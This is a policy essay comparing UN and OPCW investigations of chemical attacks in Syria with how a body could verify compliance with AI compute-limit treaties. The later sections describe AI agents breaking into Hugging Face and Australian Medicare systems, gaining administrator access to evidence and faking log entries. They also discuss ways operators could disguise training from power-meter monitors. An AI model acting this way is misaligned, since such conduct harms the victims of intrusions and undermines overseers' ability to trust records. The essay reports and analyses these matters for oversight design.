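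Governments that wanted the work to continue took it to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. According to Arias, 65 member states, a third of the total, asked for a special session. In June 2018 the session voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Arias created the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) to do this, and it began work in June 2019, according to the OPCW (2026).

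Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* counts five reports by the team, covering seven attacks. The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court would require. The first report, which Al-Bab (2020) quotes, is the most specific and gives the time of day, the aircraft and the airbase. The Algemeiner's *Syrian Air Force May Have Dropped Chlorine Bomb on Town* and Arab News' *Watchdog blames Syria’s air force for deadly chlorine attack* (2023) describe later reports, and EEAS's *Syria* (2026), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, describes the latest.

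| Report | Attack | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24 and 30 March 2017 | Syrian jets dropped sarin bombs, affecting at least 16 and 60 people |
| April 2020 | Ltamenah hospital, 25 March 2017 | A Syrian helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof, affecting at least 30 |
| April 2021 | Saraqueb, 4 February 2018 | A helicopter under the control of the Tiger Forces, a Syrian unit, dropped chlorine |
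| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | The Syrian air force dropped two chlorine cylinders, killing 43 people |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Islamic State used mustard gas |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | A Syrian helicopter dropped chlorine, injuring 35 named people |

Ghouta is missing from the table because the IIT, like the JIM, takes up incidents that the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission has examined, and the UN investigated Ghouta before that mission existed. As a result, no international body with the power to name attackers has done so for the deadliest chemical attack of the war.

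The Assad government called the Saraqueb report "fabricated" and denied ever using poison gas, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. Syria and Russia also argued that the OPCW had no right to assign blame, since the CWC does not mention doing so and enforcement belongs to the Security Council. The members who voted for the decision thought a ban on chemical weapons meant little if nobody could say who had broken it.

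A more specific challenge came in 2019, when an OPCW inspector's assessment of the Douma attack leaked. The inspector, Ian Henderson, thought it more likely that someone had placed the cylinders by hand than dropped them from the air. The OPCW's leadership said he had not been a member of the Fact-Finding Mission and had lacked much of its evidence. The IIT later considered whether rebels had staged the attack and rejected the idea. The OPCW would have been in a stronger position had it addressed Henderson's argument in its first report on Douma, before the dispute became a scandal.

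The 2018 decision also left a gap because, as Arias explained, it orders attribution only for Syria. For other countries it endorses the principle, but members must decide case by case. Arias said they would "never" have given the staff a general power to name attackers. In the meantime, the OPCW may lend experts to a state that runs its own investigation.

Ukraine tested the arrangement when it published a national report in November 2026. Britain told OPCW members that the organisation's staff had found the report's methods up to their own standard. Britain then asked for "independent OPCW identification of those responsible" as the next step, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. The request shows that a national report settles little when the country that wrote it is at war with the country it accuses.

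### What has come out since Assad fell

In 2013 Syria declared 26 chemical weapons sites and about 1,300 tonnes of agents. According to the UN's *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*, information given to the OPCW suggests that more than 100 other sites may have been involved. Bashar al-Assad's government collapsed in December 2024, and its successor let OPCW inspectors in. About a year later, they had visited 23 sites in eight deployments and found at least two that Syria probably should have declared.

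In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs of the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017 (ABC Color, *ONU ve un avance "trascendental" el hallazgo de armas químicas*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it "a momentous discovery" (Guldogan, *UN hails major breakthrough in efforts to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons legacy*, 2026). Syria's representative at the OPCW said the find included more than 70 rockets and bombs, raw ingredients for sarin, and stores of hexamine. According to Defence24, this inventory comes from Damascus, and the OPCW has independently confirmed only the broader find.

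The bombs strongly support the findings on 2017. They show that Assad's army had kept and hidden the type of weapon that investigators said it had dropped, and the rebels had no air force to drop such bombs. They are weaker evidence about Ghouta, where the weapons were rockets, although stores of hexamine fit the recipe that Sellström described.

In June Syria amended its declaration and added a production facility. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under its supervision since 2014. Nineteen of the 26 problems the OPCW raised with Syria's original declaration remain open. Syria's UN ambassador told the Security Council in September that Israeli strikes had at times completely halted the destruction work.

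OPCW members have rewarded the cooperation. In July 2026 they restored Syria's voting rights, according to AP (2026). Their suspension in 2021 had been the first such penalty against any member. At a meeting in November, the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, spoke of "important progress", as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports. Syria's emergency minister, Raed al-Saleh, told the same meeting that Damascus had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and helped inspectors meet witnesses, according to the newspaper's Arabic edition.

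These documents could show who ordered the Ghouta attack, if the order was ever written down. Investigators should still treat them with some care, because Syria's president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, led the insurgents who overthrew Assad. His government has an interest in showing Assad's guilt, just as Assad's government had an interest in blaming the rebels. The Kafr Zeita investigation was the first in which Syria cooperated with the IIT, according to Table.Media's *OPCW* (2026). It reached the same kind of conclusion as the earlier reports, written while Syria was obstructing the team, which makes it less likely that the new government is influencing the results.

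### Criminal cases

A finding against an air force is not enough to convict any individual, because prosecutors need to prove who gave an order and who knew what it was for.

The best-known case over Ghouta is in France. In November 2023 French judges issued arrest warrants for Assad, his brother Maher and two generals, for complicity in war crimes and crimes against humanity. France's highest court annulled Assad's warrant in July 2025 because he had immunity as head of state when the judges issued it. He had since lost office, and judges issued a new warrant within days. Assad lives in Russia, which is unlikely to hand him over. Survivors and their lawyers have also filed complaints with prosecutors in Germany and Sweden.

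The International Criminal Court has had no role. Syria did not join the court under Assad, and in 2014 Russia and China vetoed a resolution to refer the war to it. In December 2016 the General Assembly, where there is no veto, set up an office to collect evidence for future trials. The IIT shares its material with that office.

The new Syrian government says it wants to hold the perpetrators to account, and it may be able to reach officers who stayed in the country. In a November 2026 statement, Britain still listed identifying perpetrators and ensuring accountability among the remaining work.

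### What leaving out blame bought, and what it cost

When diplomats leave attribution out of a mandate, they usually do so to get investigators into the country. Syria partly fits this pattern. Assad's government admitted the 2013 mission, which was not allowed to assign blame, but never cooperated with the IIT, whose job was to identify those responsible. However, it also kept the 2013 mission waiting for months, and it let the inspectors into Ghouta while the United States was threatening air strikes. That threat probably did more to persuade it than the limits on the mandate.

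Leaving the question of responsibility open helped the Security Council agree. Russia could accept that someone had used sarin in Ghouta and still blame the rebels. Eleven days after the report came out, the Council unanimously ordered Syria to give up its chemical weapons. A report that named the Syrian army would have made Russia's vote much harder to get. The JIM had unanimous support too, and the Council renewed it in November 2016 even after the JIM had blamed Syrian forces. That support was gone within a year, and the IIT began with 24 governments voting against it.

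Naming the attacker did not stop the attacks either. The JIM first blamed Syrian forces in August 2016, and about five weeks later a Syrian helicopter dropped chlorine on Kafr Zeita. Attribution did have consequences, but they came slowly. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights a year after the IIT's first report, and the international partnership against impunity was still citing the team's work in March 2026 (French Foreign Ministry, *International Partnership against impunity for the use of chemical weapons*, 2026).

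The mission's silence about who was responsible harmed the survivors of Ghouta, because it let the attacker's allies go on disputing the obvious for years. The harm would have been worse if the 2013 inspectors had been careless. Scientists could later compare the Ghouta sarin with Syria's stockpile only because the inspectors had sealed, divided and documented their samples, even though they were not allowed to assign responsibility themselves. This is a good argument for establishing the facts first and assigning blame later, through a second body that can use the same evidence. But in Syria the second body had to be created by a vote after the attacks, and no such vote was ever held for Ghouta.

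## What investigators would need to establish in an AI dispute

The UN inspectors who went to Ghouta had a date, a place and people who had breathed the gas. In an AI compliance dispute, investigators might start with much less. Suppose several governments have agreed not to train any AI model with more than a fixed amount of computing, and one of them accuses a rival of exceeding that limit in a data centre on the rival's own soil. Training means adjusting a model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until the model performs well. It leaves no patients or craters to examine, and from the road the building looks the same whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

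In some AI disputes, as in a gas attack, the victim would have evidence. If one state's AI system broke into another's computers, for example, the victim could show investigators the damage and its own records. But an agreement on AI would probably also ban things that have no obvious victim, such as an oversized training run, an undeclared stock of chips or the release of a model the parties consider too dangerous.

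### What counts as a breach

Computing is easier to measure than danger, so researchers often write the rule as a limit on computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses such limits as a proxy because the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to discuss a better rule. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, states can limit either the total number of operations or the number per second. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers.

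Inspectors can check computing speed on the day they arrive by counting chips, because speed depends on the hardware. Total computation depends on what the chips have been doing for months, which inspectors can learn only from records or from people.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, gives the fullest breakdown of what investigators would need to establish. They would check that the operator produced its declared models and outputs in the way it claims, that these follow the agreed rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody is running a hidden data centre. If the agreement only caps the number of chips a state may own, searching for hidden data centres is enough, but a ban on large training runs also needs most of the other checks.

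Investigators looking for undeclared work would be trying to prove that something did not happen, which *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists among the basic challenges of the field. The paper concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort, including installing special monitoring hardware. Until then, investigators would have to rely on whatever evidence the operator had kept.

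| Evidence | How perishable | How forgeable | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and serial numbers | Chips last for years, but trucks can move them | Labels are easy to copy, thousands of working chips are not | Where a country keeps its computing power |
| Detailed power readings | Gone at once unless a meter is recording | Hard if inspectors control the meter, though the operator can disguise the load | How busy the site is |
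| Training logs | An operator can delete them in minutes | Easy to write, harder to make consistent with a real run | Training methods and data |
| Model weights | One hidden copy is enough to preserve them | An operator can hand over a different model | The model itself |
| Staff interviews | Memories fade slowly, but people leave | Loyal staff can lie or rehearse | Whatever the employee knows |

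### Counting chips

In an AI dispute, the physical evidence most like a bomb crater is the AI chips, and a large training run needs thousands of them. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors follow random samples of chips from the factory to the scrapyard, using cameras and hard-to-copy markings to check who owns each chip and where it is. A serial number alone proves little because anyone can print a label. It is more useful if inspectors can compare it with the manufacturer's sales records and the manufacturer is not helping the accused state.

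Random sampling works well for detecting diverted chips. If an operator has diverted one chip in every 100, inspectors who choose 300 at random from the full list have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one missing one. But they need a complete list and the right to see any chip they choose. A single missing chip could also be an innocent loss.

Chips sold before anyone kept such a list are a harder problem. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024. An inventory that missed one per cent of 2 million chips would leave out 20,000, enough for a very large training run. Inspectors can search for hidden data centres with satellite images and visit suspicious sites. Baker and colleagues treat these methods only as supplements, because an operator could build data centres underwater or spread the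 chips over many small sites.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long checked that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines what each of the agency's tools could offer for AI. The comparison is useful for counting chips but less useful for finding out what they do, because a chip can switch between permitted and forbidden work without being moved.

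### Reading the power meter

Investigators could use a site's electricity consumption to find out whether it is training a model. In a typical large training run, the chips all compute together and then exchange their results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for that rhythm and tested whether it could distinguish training from inference, the ordinary running of a finished model. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training and the meter took at least two readings a second, the detector caught at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of one per cent.

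They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the detector, and in its strongest form it hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute windows. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs. In small-scale training, an operator using this disguise also needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to get an equally good model.

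Inspectors could clamp an electricity meter to the incoming cable, where the operator cannot control it. They would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. The readings reveal few secrets, so a government should find the meter easier to accept than a search of its files.

The main weakness of this evidence is that all the test data came from a simulation rather than a working data centre. The detector also responds to the rhythm rather than to training itself, so other machines with a similar cycle can set it off. The day-long test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, so an inspectorate that ran it every day on 100 honest sites would expect to wrongly suspect one of them about every ten days.

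The rhythm also doesn't show how many operations a run used. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the total by multiplying the chips' energy use by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy, but that efficiency varies with the type of work, the temperature and the age of the chips. If the estimate were 20 per cent too high, a lawful run of 9 × 10^25 operations would appear to use 1.08 × 10^26, above a limit of 10^26. Investigators would have to report a range, and a government slightly over the limit would insist on the low end.

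### Logs and weights

To establish what a training run involved, investigators need the operator's code, training data and the copies of the weights saved during training. Baker and colleagues propose that trusted computers re-run random segments of the training and check whether they get roughly the same results. This would make it hard to invent a false training history, although they warn that an operator might still manage it and that inspectors would need further tests.

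Re-running can check only the work an operator admits to. To find the rest, investigators would add up the declared work and compare it with the chip-hours or energy the site used. A large remainder would suggest a hidden run. Logs and power readings are therefore much more informative together than separately, just as blood samples in Ghouta were more informative alongside samples from the rockets.

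Some of this evidence exists only if somebody installs equipment before the dispute. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the data passing into and out of a group of AI chips, so that verifiers could examine it later. The device would provide raw evidence of how the operator used those chips, but not of how it used chips the verifiers didn't know about.

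If the alleged breach is a banned deployment, the best evidence is what users typed and what the model answered. These records may contain medical details or classified intelligence, so Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could delete them after a short period, perhaps days. That would protect privacy but ruin many investigations, because the records would be gone if a government took a month to write its complaint. Cost does not justify such quick deletion, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the records for a month adds roughly 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing the data.

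An operator can reduce the risk of forgery without revealing its files by regularly giving inspectors a hash of each one, a short code computed from the file's contents. If anyone later changed a file, its hash would no longer match the one inspectors hold. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could also use hashes to choose a random sample of data for the operator to keep. An operator that recorded false data from the start could still deceive inspectors.

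The finished weights can outlast all the other records. A large model may take up terabytes, but these fit on a few ordinary disks, which an engineer could carry out of the building. Operators will also guard the weights more closely than any other secret, because anyone who steals them can use the model. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have checked, where a model can be tested without being revealed. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that such tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or firms to expose their secrets.

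A model's weights are poor evidence that a limit on training computation was broken, though. The operator could submit an older or weaker model. Even with the right model, investigators could measure what it can do but could not work out from that how many operations were used to train it, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

### Asking the staff

Investigators could start interviewing people before any of this equipment was built. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these counts leave out many of the people who built the data centres or supplied the chips. A government that wanted everyone on a project of that size to lie would run a considerable risk that someone would tell the truth.

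Baker and colleagues suggest bringing relevant employees, one at a time, to a building that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the employer could not tell who had talked. This would protect them better than UNSGM witnesses, whose interviews the host state's observer may attend. The inspectors and the operator would agree on the questions in advance to keep trade secrets out of the interviews.

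A careful violator would use a small group of loyal, closely watched people and tell no one else. That group may get smaller as AI takes over more of the engineering. Interviews are therefore much better at exposing a large, careless violation than a small, disciplined one.

### An illustration: a run that ends before the inspectors arrive

In a hypothetical case, an agreement forbids any training run of more than 10^26 operations. A state starts a run on the day another state complains to the UN, using 20,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together the chips perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second, so the run would reach the limit in 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

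The Syria mission waited 150 days to enter the country. With the same delay, inspectors in this case would arrive five days after the run crossed the limit. The run would probably be even further along, because the complaining state would first need time to notice it. With 100,000 chips, the run would take about 29 days, and the state could finish five in a row before inspectors arrived.

The disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tested would slow the state down. The last column of the table applies the overhead they found, 93 to 267 per cent, though that range may not hold for runs of this size.

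| Chips | Days to reach 10^26 operations | Days to get an equally good model in disguise |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 145 | 279 to 531 |
| 50,000 | 58 | 112 to 212 |
| 100,000 | 29 | 56 to 106 |

Even with the disguise, the state with 100,000 chips would finish long before day 150. If the UN met the three-day timetable in the Guidelines and Procedures, inspectors would arrive with at least 26 days of computing left and could watch the run.

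After 150 days the chips would probably still be in the building, their manufacturer would have its sales records, and the electricity company would have its bills. At about one kilowatt per chip, roughly what Kimpson and colleagues assume, the run would use about 70 million kilowatt-hours, however many chips shared the work. The bills would show that the site had used enough electricity for an illegal run, but running a popular chatbot could use just as much.

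Second-by-second power readings would exist only if somebody had installed a suitable meter beforehand. They would need little storage, since two readings a second for 145 days come to 25 million numbers, or about 100 megabytes. The operator could have deleted the logs, and the model weights could be anywhere, but the engineers would still remember what they had worked on.

Without a meter or deposited hashes, investigators would have to rely on witnesses and other people's records, much as the Syria mission did in the Khan al-Assal case. They might conclude that a forbidden run was likely, but they would struggle to prove it to a government that did not want to believe them.

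Baker and colleagues discuss what to do when findings are ambiguous. Inspectors could ask for clarification, concentrate on one site or use more intrusive methods. In extreme cases, they could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation, which would prevent those chips from finishing a run. A pause would be very expensive for an innocent operator, and a government that was already keeping inspectors out would have little reason to agree to it.

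States could also make stalling a breach of the agreement. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume a state has something to hide if it refuses to cooperate. The UNSGM has no such rule. A rule like this would give an accused government a reason to admit inspectors within days, though it would be hard on one that was protecting an unrelated military secret.

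### How METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in

No state has yet brought a dispute of this kind, but investigators have had some practice with AI incidents. In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally.

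METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail the terms on which OpenAI admitted outside investigators. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reached an agreement with the company on 29 July, 16 days after the attack ended. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, were on the premises that evening. They planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all. They published their findings on 26 August.

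The investigation could move quickly because OpenAI wanted it, but OpenAI also had a great deal of control over it. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for, and OpenAI chose the period that the investigators would cover. It could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after the chosen period ended. Syria also wanted a narrow inquiry in 2013, but the Secretary-General held out for a wider one, and METR had no mandate that would have let it do the same.

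Within those limits, the access was good. OpenAI first gave the investigators only about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions, which it had selected. After they said in an early draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided a fuller set of about 1,300. It also handed over more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and the investigators interviewed nine researchers. To test the fuller set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated from this that the agents in the set had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the message board. Many of the transcripts had pieces missing, so the set captured only a little over 90 per cent of that activity.

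An inspector in a dispute between states could use the same test. It works because the messages and the transcripts are separate records of the same events, so comparing them reveals gaps in either one. However, all the records came from OpenAI, and the investigators could not search the company's systems themselves.

The chain of custody was flawed because the suspects had access to the evidence. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that held them. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed anything important but could not rule it out. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had faked, apparently as small experiments. A UN laboratory has to track who carried a sample, but investigators in an AI dispute would also have to check whether the agents had altered the evidence.

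Three people had six days to review over a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. METR reported that Sol made errors and that the reviewers could not rule out deliberate deception. Biological investigators have a related worry about automated "black box" tests, but they do not suspect the equipment of deceiving them deliberately.

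METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. It admitted that it had considered whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this had influenced its judgement in drafting, but it stood by its conclusions. Any investigator who needs an invitation to the next case will feel some of this pressure, and so might a Secretary-General who depends on a host state's consent.

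According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, in earlier proposals METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, METR got the transcripts and interviews but could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from accessing. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

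Critics objected more to the terms of the investigation than to the investigators. One reader, commenting on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* posted on the forum LessWrong, called the conditions extremely restrictive and asked for investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also pointed to matters OpenAI had still not disclosed. Both complaints are fair, but without OpenAI's invitation there would have been no outside report that August.

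### Australia's parliamentary inquiry

Australia's case shows what can happen when an injured government has to detect a breach itself. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI learnt of the breach in August, while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

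A parliamentary committee already conducting a broader inquiry into AI took up the matter at a public hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Its 12 members questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who apologised. Sam Altman, the company's head, had declined to appear. The hearings also covered subjects unrelated to hacking, such as musicians' copyright (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

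Kwon conceded to the committee that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The breach was of a government's own computers, whose records it had every right to inspect. A government looking for a training run in another country would have no such records.

OpenAI held most of the evidence. The company said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Each day of that review cost more than all the computing METR used in its six days. Anthropic, a rival company, told the committee it had searched hundreds of millions of its own transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites. Committee members could ask how Anthropic had searched, but they could not practically repeat a search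 of that size during a hearing.

Public questioning still achieved something METR's visit could not, because Kwon had to explain the delay to elected politicians and say what the company would do differently. He promised OpenAI would tell victims at once, even with partial information, and he supported mandatory reporting of such incidents. The government has set up its own task force to investigate the breaches and is considering whether OpenAI broke Australian law.

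## How a UN investigator for AI disputes could be built

The General Assembly built the UNSGM on an existing rule. When it first asked for an investigation in 1980, the Geneva Protocol had banned gas attacks for more than fifty years, so their legality was not in dispute. Governments have not agreed on comparable limits for AI, such as how large a model a state may train or which models it may release, so an investigator would have no standard to judge the facts against.

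The nearest thing is a set of understandings between the United States and China. In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Neither government's quoted statement mentions investigation. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

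In November Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included this agreement. An investigator could not check whether either country was complying, because no text defines which decisions are covered or how much a human has to do.

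The General Assembly created the UN's two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarises existing research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others. Neither has a mandate to investigate a state.

People who draft AI agreements have mostly borrowed from nuclear and chemical treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) draws on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the CWC, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) reviews the CWC and the BWC among other precedents. No author seems to have proposed the UNSGM as a model for AI, so nobody has yet had a chance to criticise the comparison made here.

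### A rule that investigators can test

Before investigators can start, somebody has to turn the legal question into technical ones. Trapp, a chemist who advised the CWC's negotiators and later worked at the OPCW, writes in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) that each technical test must bear directly on the legal question, use accepted scientific methods with known margins of error, and have agreed criteria for interpreting the result.

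A limit on training computation could pass these tests, since investigators can estimate the number of operations and state their margin of error. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would need, at minimum, a definition of "involved" before it could pass.

The most detailed rules available are in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop anyone building AI far cleverer than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

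The limit on chips makes the limit on training easier to enforce. Sixteen H100s at maximum speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would take two years to reach 10^24 operations. A cheat who wanted to finish sooner would need a larger cluster, which is easier to find.

The draft also does not require investigators to prove intent. If a developer exceeds the limits without permission, the parties assume that it was trying to build a superintelligence. This is harsh on a company that miscounted, but intent is much harder to establish than the number of chip-hours used.

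A limit on computing would also need regular changes as developers learn to build better models with less of it. The CWC avoids this problem by banning any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps as a weapon, so it already covers poisons nobody has invented yet. Under the draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a limit at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. Investigators would have to establish which limit applied when a training run took place, and the treaty should specify what happens to a run already under way.

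### Who may ask, and who may say no

Any UN member can ask for a UNSGM investigation, and this rule should carry over to AI almost unchanged, because a small country without large data centres has as much interest as anyone in whether a superpower keeps its promises. The UNSGM can also investigate without a Security Council vote, which is worth keeping. The table compares the UNSGM with three alternatives.

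| | Who can start it | Who can stop it | Access | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSGM | Any UN member | The Secretary-General or the host state | When the host agrees | Last used in 2013 |
| CWC challenge inspection | Any party | Three quarters of the Executive Council, within 12 hours | Within 108 hours of the team's arrival | No request in the first 24 years |
| IAEA special inspection | The agency | The state, by refusing | No fixed notice period | Two attempts, one refused |
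| Scher and colleagues' draft | A party or the council | The United States or China | Within 24 hours | Only a proposal |

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most useful rule. Under Article IX, any party can demand an inspection of any site in another party's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council stops it. To do so, 31 of the council's 41 members must agree within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accuser and the accused may not vote. A powerful state therefore needs the votes of many other members to block an inspection, whereas a permanent member of the Security Council can block one with its own vote.

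Scher and colleagues chose the opposite rule. Their council would start with two members, the United States and China, and would have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own data centres. They argue that no AI agreement can work without both countries. They would also let each country do its own verification, using everything the technical body collects. That might satisfy the United States and China, which have satellites and spies. It would offer much less to a country that has neither and suspects the United States or China of breaking the agreement.

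The CWC's voting rule would not work in a council of two either. If the United States accused China, both would have to abstain and nobody would be left to vote. A UN investigator would need a council of perhaps 20 or 30 states, including some without advanced AI. The draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country is a good safeguard against harassment.

### Why nobody demanded a challenge inspection

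Having the right to demand an inspection has not led governments to use it. In the first five years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but never asked for a challenge inspection. By 2021 no other party had asked for one either.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria. Any coalition member that belonged to the convention could have made the request on its own.

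Part of the explanation is probably that an accuser has a lot to lose. It must give the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a spy or an intercepted phone call. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim innocence. If the council thinks the request was abusive, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the cost. The accused may also demand an inspection in return.

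Governments also had gentler options. Trapp describes how the OPCW, to avoid political animosity, treated many early failures as implementation problems and did not use the term "non-compliance". This worked well for late paperwork, but the longer nobody makes a formal accusation, the more hostile one looks.

The threat of challenge inspections may have deterred cheating without anyone having to carry it out. This effect can't be measured, however, and a threat will deter less over time if governments are known to be reluctant to carry it out.

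The OPCW (2025) says its own staff cannot begin an investigation, however credible the allegation. The IAEA, by contrast, can begin one without waiting for a government to accuse another. Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the agency, counts two attempts at a special inspection. In the first, in Romania in 1992, the agency investigated secret plutonium experiments under the former Ceausescu government and had results within about four months. North Korea refused the second in 1993.

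A UN investigator for AI should be able to open an investigation at any party's request or on the basis of its own data, for example if a power meter showed unexplained training. When it acted on its own data, no government would have to reveal its sources or make an enemy.

An investigator that could act on information without waiting for a government to take it up would also help those who cannot request an investigation under the UNSGM. Taiwan, for example, is not a UN member, but it makes most of the world's AI chips and presumably has good records of who bought them. Scher and colleagues suggest including Taiwan through a separate arrangement, like the one under which the IAEA inspects its nuclear sites. They also suggest offering asylum to employees who report violations.

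### Getting into the data centre

The UNSGM asks for the host's consent after somebody has made an accusation, which is the worst time to ask. The CWC's parties consented when they joined. The timetable is in an annex, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*:

1. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country.
2. Within 36 hours of their arrival, it takes them to the edge of the site.
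3. If the two sides disagree about the boundary, they have up to 72 hours to settle it there.
4. Within 108 hours of their arrival, the inspectors must be inside.

If Syria had owed the UN this kind of access in 2013, the inspectors would have waited days instead of months. An AI agreement should copy this duty to grant access, but it could not copy all of the rules about what happens inside an inspected site.

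Under the CWC's managed access rules, a chemical plant can protect its secrets by covering equipment, removing papers from offices and logging off computers. Inspectors looking for nerve gas can still take samples. In a data centre, however, the computers hold most of the evidence, so an operator who logged them all off would leave inspectors with little to examine.

Two other CWC rules would carry over better. A host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way. An operator could keep its code secret but would have to offer something else, such as allowing inspectors to re-run part of the training on the operator's machines. The host may also limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. For AI, a program could check an operator's files and report only whether a training run had exceeded the limit. Both sides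 would have to trust the program, but an operator might worry that the inspectors had hidden something in it.

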